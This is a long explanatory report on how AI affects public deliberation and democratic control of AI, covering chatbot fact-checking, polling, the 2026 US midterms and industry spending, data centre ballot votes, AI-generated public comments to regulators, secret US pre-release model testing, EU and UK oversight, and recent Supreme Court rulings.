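Chatbots are currently little help in settling such disputes. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center gave them AI-generated images of election fraud, most failed to recognise the fakes, even ones they had made themselves. They still failed after a California law began to require companies to offer free detection tools. Tests like this can only show chatbots mistaking fakes for real images. A lying politician would benefit if chatbots called real photographs fake, and researchers would have to include genuine photographs to measure how often that happens.

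### Has the alarm been overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that people already had access to far more misinformation than they wanted to read, so using AI to make more would change little. They also expected better-looking fakes to add little, because people could already make misleading content without AI, and most people who share it care more about its message than its quality. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* adds that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

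The 2026 midterms fit this view fairly well. Campaigns spent over 2,000 times as much on AI ads as in 2024, without any obvious effect on who won. The public also stayed interested in finding things out. According to *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026), about 90% of Americans heard about the results, and most sought them out.

Others think the damage is slower and would not show up in a study of one election. Lia Merivaki, a political scientist who surveys election officials, calls the threat to election administration systemic. Officials in these surveys worry that AI content could undermine trust in the whole process. Bode and Groome describe that trust as the officials' most valuable asset. A voter might see a hundred fakes, believe none of them, and gradually stop believing real footage too. That voter would be harder to inform, even if no single fake had changed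 their vote.

Such a decline would be hard to detect at first. Suppose trust in election results falls by one percentage point a year. Researchers comparing two surveys of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only changes larger than about 4.4 points, so they would have to wait more than four years. And if everyone is exposed to the same doubts, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

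The absence of an effect in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against slow harm, but it is not evidence that slow harm is happening. People who expect a slow loss of trust need to say which measure should fall, and by how much, so that others can check. People who think the alarm is overblown need broader evidence, because most of what they have concerns misinformation and votes, and a public can become worse at judging arguments without either changing much.

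### Has anyone tracked deliberation over time?

No regular survey measures everything a public needs to deliberate. The closest is probably an index by V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts on each country to rate its political debate every year. They rate, for example, whether politicians give reasons for their positions and respect counterarguments, and how widely the public debates important policies. V-Dem's 2022 report, with data up to 2021, found that respect for counterarguments had declined in more than 30 countries. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have started that decline.

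The index relies on experts' impressions and mostly covers how politicians behave, so it would probably miss a change in how well ordinary people can judge an unfamiliar proposal.

Polls measure some of what public deliberation depends on, including where people turn for news. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports from Pew's data that 54% of Americans said in 2018 that they would turn first to their preferred news organisation for breaking news, and that this had fallen to 36% by 2025. Part of the fall may come from a change in the survey, because Pew added answer options in 2025, according to PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026). One of the new options was AI chatbots, which only 1% chose.

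AI could also make these trends harder to track. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, argues that polls have not become worse but that pollsters now have to deal with fake respondents and surveys that use AI in place of people. If more bots answer surveys, public opinion could appear to change when it has not.

### Separating AI from everything else

If a good measure showed a decline in the public's capacity to deliberate after 2022, AI would be only one possible cause. The share of Americans under 30 who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 9% in 2020 to 39% in 2026 (Matsa, 2026, *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*). The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005, and its two parties had been growing more hostile to each other for decades before chatbots existed.

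Researchers could separate these causes by comparing places that got an AI product at different times. Suppose that average scores on a test of political knowledge fall from 60 to 55 in regions with AI search summaries and from 61 to 58 in regions without them. Social media and polarisation affect both groups, so they may explain the three points that both lost. The summaries might explain the other two points lost in the regions that had them, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Google introduced its summaries in different countries and languages at different times, which would make such a study possible, though few places are now without AI.

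Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterms. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that these people became less polarised on political issues but also knew less about the news. Researchers could also pay people to stop using chatbots. They might find that one part of the capacity to deliberate improves while another declines, and would then have to decide how much each part matters.

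Some causes may be impossible to separate from AI because AI works through them. Pew researchers who studied Americans' web browsing in March 2025 found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. The searches may have differed in other ways, but if summaries keep readers away from news sites, they could help put local newspapers out of business. A study that compared only towns with equally healthy newspapers would miss this harm. An experiment that paid a few residents to give up AI would also miss it, because the local paper would close anyway.

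## Surveys of public opinion and the 2026 US midterm vote

Most US adults (64%) think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly. These figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

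Other polls had similar results. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. The article also cites a Quinnipiac University poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That category is broad, since someone who is "somewhat concerned" might want to ban the most powerful models or just want the government to look into the risk.

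*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An American majority for slowing AI down therefore doesn't reliably show what people in the rest of the world want.

### What people know

Broad informed consent also requires people to understand the policy reasonably well, and the evidence on their understanding is thinner and older. In December 2022, Pew researchers asked Americans to identify six everyday uses of AI, such as product recommendations, and 30% got all six right (*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023). In an August 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, about 45% of respondents thought ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer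 in a database. A language model instead builds its answer by repeatedly predicting what text should come next.

People can judge a rule despite mistakes like these, just as patients can want drugs tested without understanding trial data. Knowing which rules exist and what the alternatives are matters more. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, yet most knew of no law or policy that applied to it in their country. Pollsters rarely test whether people know what a particular AI law requires.

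Unless a poll tests whether respondents have a view, it's easy to mistake a polite guess for one. In a 1980 experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. A poll showing 60% support for a real but obscure AI bill could include many such guesses.

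### Whom people trust to govern AI

Americans want someone to control AI but doubt most of the organisations that might do so. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans, of whom 82% said that AI and robots need careful management. Each person rated a random selection of organisations. University researchers and the US military ranked highest as developers of AI and Facebook ranked lowest, but only about half of the public had at least a fair amount of confidence in even the top two.

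More recent answers depend on how the pollster words the question. In August 2024, 62% of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The following spring, Pew asked people in 25 countries a simpler question, whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI. Americans split almost evenly, with 44% saying yes and 47% no. The presidency had changed hands between the two surveys, so wording may explain only part of the difference. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

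Ratings like these show which institutions people like, but not whether they would accept a rule from one institution and reject the same rule from another. To find out, a researcher could describe the same testing requirement to all respondents and randomly vary whether an agency, a court, a treaty body or the company itself had imposed it. If 60% accepted the rule from an agency and 45% accepted it from the company, the 15-point gap would directly measure how much less legitimate the rule seemed when it came from the company.

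### How much AI influenced the vote

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Polls differ widely on how much AI influenced the result. Just before the vote, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited two polls in which hardly anyone ranked AI as their top issue. After the vote, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited polls in which more than half of voters said AI or data centres were important to their decision.

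| Source of the figure | What voters told the pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, cited by Hashim and colleagues | AI or data centres were the most important issue (free choice of answer) | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, cited by Hashim and colleagues | AI was the most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
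| Exit polls cited by Reason | Data centres were a top issue | A majority |

These results can all be right. Someone asked to name one issue will probably name the economy, which came first in the Times/Siena poll with 22%, but someone rating a list can call every issue on it major. Larger shares of voters did cite corruption and the cost of living. AI seems to have been a common concern that very few people put first.

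Hashim and colleagues also argue that AI fed into worries about corruption, lost jobs and electricity bills, and that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of it. They quote Brad Carson, who leads the pro-regulation network Public First, on the value of small groups of voters with intense views. Gun safety and abortion have rarely been top-five issues either, but the people who vote on them can decide a close race.

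### Crypto money and AI money

Technology companies and their investors spent heavily through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the total for crypto and AI committees at $250 million. Crypto committees, which mainly wanted friendlier rules for digital currencies, accounted for $170 million of that. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

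The AI money came from two main networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future favours light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, favours stronger safeguards. A defeat for "AI money" could therefore mean that either network lost.

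White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million in crypto and AI money behind the losing side and $28.3 million behind the winning side in the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the midterms. But the crypto industry spent about $64 million of the losing money trying to keep one Democrat, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, out of the Senate. Without that race, more of the money backed winners than losers.

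Going by White's notes on each race, AI groups spent only about $7 million on the losing candidates. Nearly $1 million of that came from Public First, which supported a Republican in an Alabama primary; the candidate lost in November.

The AI industry mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The one competitive race where it spent heavily was in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind Republican senator Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

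The networks' biggest fight was a June Democratic primary in New York City, where they spent over $21 million for and against Alex Bores. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans. Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, Stan reports. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supports regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

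Public First did better in November. Bloomberg reported on 7 November that it had spent over $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates had won. Win rates mean little, however, without knowing how safe the seats were. Fairshake, the biggest crypto committee, claimed a 92% success rate, and White found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

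The spending totals are also hard to reconcile. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, so the two networks together seem to have used far more than $79 million. The $79 million figure covers only spending on House and Senate seats, which may explain part of the gap.

### What the campaigns told voters about AI

Super PACs that had raised money because of AI told voters little about it. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. The ads from both networks of super PACs largely avoided AI, as Curi (2026) also notes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, so a voter could have watched dozens of them without learning that anyone disagreed about AI regulation. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA",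 and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

Candidates and smaller groups were more forthcoming. According to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres. An ad in Montana featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed a cabinet-level agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He won his Senate race despite an opposing ad that used deepfakes.

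El-Sayed's win is probably the nearest thing to a federal vote for a specific AI programme, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. The party took at least seven Senate seats from the Republicans, including its first in Kansas since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry* (Franzen, 2026). Most of the money from billionaires had gone to Republican campaigns, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026), so many donors with no interest in AI also backed losing candidates.

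The same problem affects a figure in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost when it was published, 13 had records that Newsweek rated as favourable to the AI industry. To tell whether those records hurt them, one would need to know how many Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts had such records. If 70% did, chance alone would produce 13 or more out of 15 about one time in eight.

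### Data centres on the ballot

Voters decided on actual rules in local votes about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 such measures, and voters went against data centres in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four places there, including Defiance, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua, banned all data centres. Voters in Perry, Ohio, chose a milder rule that sets conditions for big operators seeking tax breaks. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

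The figure of 40 out of 41 overstates how united the country is, because questions tend to reach the ballot where many people are already angry. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports large majorities against them in its exit polls. In Ohio, 71% favoured a temporary ban on new ones.

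The reasons were mostly local. Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and about who gets to decide what a town looks like, according to Trapnell and to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Someone could vote for a ban for all these reasons and have no opinion on how companies should test an AI model before releasing it.

### Is this informed consent?

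On one reading, the midterms show that the public can still form a view on AI and enforce it against rich opponents. The local votes support this well. Voters were judging a specific proposal for a place they knew, and could weigh jobs and tax revenue against noise and higher bills. Some also made connections that a poll would miss. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who says that rural Texans saw the same politicians closing their schools and giving billions to data centres.

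Winning candidates also made promises that voters can judge them on at the next election. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Texas's new senator, James Talarico, has called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which may cost $3.3 billion. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wanted a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

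The evidence about rich opponents is weaker. Ohio's voters did prevail against enormous spending, but the money came from the crypto industry. The AI industry hardly tested whether its money could win a close race in November. Observers quoted by Sledge think it held back because it had noticed its own unpopularity, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the observers are right, public opinion limited the industry's influence before anyone voted, which would be a sign of the public's strength. The industry's committees may also have preferred to buy goodwill from candidates who were sure to win, as the crypto committees do.

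The other reading is that the vote expressed anger about prices and data centres, which does not amount to consent to a particular AI law. This seems right for federal rules on advanced models. Few voters ranked AI as their top issue, the best-funded ads avoided the subject, and no survey shows that people knew what the rival proposals would do.

Consent to a 25-megawatt limit in Defiance comes fairly close to the full standard, but consent to the rules that would matter most if AI became dangerous is much weaker. The public behaved much like the one Lippmann described, opposing the people in charge and leaving the details to others. That power is still useful, and the public's use of it is some evidence that AI has not already ruined its ability to act on a shared problem, though a slower decline remains possible.

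Local votes could also affect AI well beyond the towns that held them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. For people who think AI is moving too fast, voting on a building site may have been the only available way to slow it. This method is crude, because it slows medical research as well as dangerous models, and companies can build elsewhere.

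### What Congress could do with the result

The new majorities can investigate AI companies, attach conditions to spending, block the president's nominees and pass bills. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He also thinks lawmakers could now consider strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful.

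Democrats can't pass the bill alone. On the morning after the election, Hashim estimated that they would likely have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

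The 73% of Americans who worry about human survival might well favor either ban on first hearing. But *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, November 2026) argues that the larger bill would cover systems people already use. Some supporters might change their minds on hearing that, and others might accept losing those systems. A pollster could find out by explaining the bill, the objection and Sanders's reply before asking for an opinion.

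## Government agencies and rule by experts

If the new Congress passes an AI law, it will probably leave most of the details to an agency. A legislature can decide that companies must test their models, but it has little time to choose the tests or replace them whenever the models improve. Agencies can also act when most voters aren't paying attention, so they are an obvious way to govern AI if the public becomes worse at deliberating.

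### Why legislatures give power away

One reason to delegate to agencies is that they employ experts. Another is credible commitment, which means making a promise that others can believe. Suppose a government promises low inflation. Before an election, ministers have a motive to cut interest rates for a quick boom. Employers and unions know this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and inflation rises even if the ministers meant to keep their word. The promise is easier to believe if a central bank sets interest rates and ministers can't easily overrule it.

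The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied this reasoning to regulation more widely. Majone (2000) argued that the European Commission was becoming less credible as it became more political, and that independent European agencies should have more of its powers. He accepted that such agencies raise problems of democratic legitimacy, but he had already argued in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998) that the answer was to make regulators more accountable without reducing their independence.

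Governments that regulate AI face the same problem. A company has less reason to spend three years making its models safer if it expects the next government to drop the rule that requires it.

Central banks provide some evidence that delegating decisions to experts works. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries between 1955 and 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and over 7% in Italy and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth was no worse where banks were independent. However, Germans' fear of inflation may explain both their independent bank and their low inflation.

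Public acceptance of an expert agency can survive a period of poor performance. In August 2022, with British inflation at about 10%, more people were dissatisfied than satisfied with the Bank of England for the first time since its survey began in 1999. Parliament still left the Bank in charge of interest rates. The Bank's accountability rules probably helped. Ministers set the inflation target, anyone can see whether the Bank has hit it, and the governor must write a public letter explaining any large miss.

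Drug approval has also survived a fall in trust. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the FDA to make the right recommendations fell from 65% in June 2023 to 53% in January 2025. Most people still take what their doctors prescribe, so they can apparently trust an agency less and still follow its decisions.

Both kinds of agency have a fairly narrow job that most people want done, and elected politicians can change it. Stopping an AI model from helping criminals break into hospitals is such a job. Deciding how quickly AI should replace office workers is not, because it creates large groups of winners and losers, and technical knowledge can't settle what they owe each other.

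### How US agencies hear the public

American agencies make up for some of their distance from voters by asking for comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency usually makes a rule in five steps:

1. It publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and explains its legal authority.
2. Anyone can send a comment, usually for 30 to 60 days.
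3. Officials consider the comments and must respond to the significant ones.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.
5. People whom the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down, for instance because the agency ignored a serious objection.

Agencies should weigh public comments by the evidence in them rather than count them as votes. One engineer who shows that a safety test doesn't work should count for more than 10,000 people who say they dislike the test. But officials also take a large number of comments as a sign that people care.

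AI weakens that inference by making letters easier to produce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one draft rule in five worries the public, and that 80% of the worrying rules attract a thousand letters, compared with 5% of the others. An official who receives a thousand letters can then be 80% sure that people are worried. If AI lets any lobbyist produce a thousand letters, so that 60% of the other rules attract them too, the official should be only 25% sure.

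It would also take 1,000 hours to read 20,000 letters at three minutes each. An agency could have AI summarise them, but the engineer's objection might then disappear into a paragraph about "technical concerns".

Government agencies were getting fake public comments before chatbots could write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality sent 7.7 million.

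AI makes fake public comments harder to spot because each one can be worded differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a federal website about a health programme in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments received. People Weiss asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance. He told the agency and withdrew the fake comments.

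Agencies can filter comments, but every filter that stops many fakes also stops some real people:

| Filter | What it stops | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Invented people and most impersonators | People without documents, or who fear retaliation |
| AI-text detector | Unedited AI text | People who write in a second language or use AI for help |
| Counting identical letters once | Copied letters | People who honestly signed a form letter |
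| Comments only in person | Nearly all automated campaigns | Carers, shift workers and many disabled people |

Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors in 2023 and found that they wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer detectors may be better, but newer models also write more like people.

Even a light check on commenters can put people off. Kelly Hickler, a planner whom Planning Magazine interviewed for *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, warns that people may not comment if they fear a data leak, and suggests asking for little more than a ZIP code. But software can supply a ZIP code too, so this check may stop almost no automated comments.

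A California bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. But an agency would still have to decide how to treat a comment from a resident who asked a chatbot to tidy up her own argument.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have favoured electric heaters over gas ones. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have encouraged manufacturers to raise heat pumps to 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, but people could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths and save $25 billion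 in health costs by 2053.

The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The Los Angeles Times traced them using public records, and Government Technology reprinted its investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

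Klink described the campaign as a way to teach residents about the cost of the rules and help them write to the board. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If that is right, only about 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 emails, so the total alone doesn't prove fraud.

Several of the emails came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, of whom two said they had sent the emails and three said they knew nothing about them.

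Finding three false emails among five is weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who has just learned of a forged letter has a strong reason to reply, and an invented person can't reply at all. The district said it could not reach a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

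It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Using someone's name without permission is equally deceptive whether a person or a machine writes the email. AI would mainly make the practice cheaper on a large scale and harder to detect.

Nobody has proved that the emails changed the result, despite the reprint's headline. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink boasted in a sponsored article that they had made "a massive difference". But Klink also counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a Trump-appointed federal prosecutor had threatened to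 sue. The rules would have passed if two board members had switched sides, and any of these pressures could have swayed two members.

The board sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date for another vote. In 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to a Sierra Club press release that CleanTechnica published as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. The Sierra Club supported the rules, so it isn't a neutral source. Its press release also cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that at least ten Bay Area people had not agreed to emails sent in their names through another platform, Speak4. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura's article appeared.

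This is the kind of failure that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe in their governance loop, where institutions can no longer learn what citizens want from what citizens send them. It also hurts real opponents of the rules. Thousands of people may have sincerely objected to paying more for a water heater, and officials now have reason to doubt their letters too.

### Testing frontier models in the United States

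President Trump created the federal government's main system for overseeing frontier AI through an executive order on 2 June 2026, without notice and comment (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They work with the government to choose those partners.

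The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would allow it. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without such a statute.

Ten days later, the government stopped a release by other means. Anthropic had launched two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, an export-control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

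The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no specific details and officials offered evidence only verbally.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the same code, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

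On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. The liberal Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the system is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

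The rules of this system remain secret. The administration finished its voluntary framework around 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages that revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

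On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include the seven-page framework itself. The government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

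### Europe and Britain

The European Union does more of its AI oversight in public. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, as the US government did in June. But the Commission's powers come from a published law that the European Parliament passed, and a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

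The Act applies in stages, and the last two dates reflect the amendments of July 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
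| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The delay illustrates Majone's commitment problem. Legislators postponed the duties for hiring and credit scoring only weeks before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies that had bet on a delay saved money that those preparing on time had already spent. The AI Office also lacks the independence Majone wanted, because it is part of the Commission, whose politicisation worried him. However, its position makes it easier for elected politicians to hold someone responsible.

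Ordinary people have less access to the EU's AI Office than companies do. The AI Act gives firms that build products on a general-purpose model a specific right to complain to the Office about the model's developer. Someone who thinks a high-risk system has treated them unfairly can complain to a national authority, but many of the duties that would support such a complaint don't apply until December 2027.

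Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, mainly advises. It tests models with the developers' agreement and publishes research, such as the study of political learning by Luettgau and colleagues. It can't block a release or order a company to hand over a model, so it needs less democratic authorisation than a regulator. Its published research can also leave the public better informed, whereas a secret test informs only the government.

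The institute's weakness is that it depends on others' cooperation. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the American order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, which on its face would include British government testers. If the secret US framework also limits sharing with foreign governments, the institute could lose access to the models it most needs to see.

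### What the Supreme Court has changed

Two recent rulings limit what Congress and American agencies can do about AI. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies objected to paying for the observers the government required on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to overturn its 1984 *Chevron* decision, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what such a law means.

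Most of the laws that agencies could apply to AI are old. Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided that releasing an untested model was an "unfair" business practice. Before 2024, a judge might have accepted that as one reasonable reading of the law, but now the judge would have to find it the best reading. Congress can still give an agency explicit discretion, for example to choose "appropriate" safety tests, but that takes a new law, which is harder to pass if legislators and the public can't agree on what AI is doing. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left little room to regulate open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

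The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from public notice and comment and from most ordinary court review. Officials can therefore use them to shut down a model in an evening, while an agency that publishes a draft rule and answers objections can spend two years on it and then lose in court. This gives officials in a hurry a reason to choose export controls, even though the process is less open.

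The second ruling makes regulators less independent. On 29 June 2026, the Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Congress had allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the Court had upheld that protection in 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of other commissions have probably lost their protection too. The Court's reasoning applies to agencies that make binding rules for private parties, judge cases against them or sue them on the government's behalf, and a strong AI regulator would do all three.

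In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by 5 votes to 4, the Court made an exception for central banking and let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal without cause (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). The majority relied on the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI regulator couldn't claim. Congress therefore probably can't copy this model for AI, even though it is the best-known example of successful delegation.

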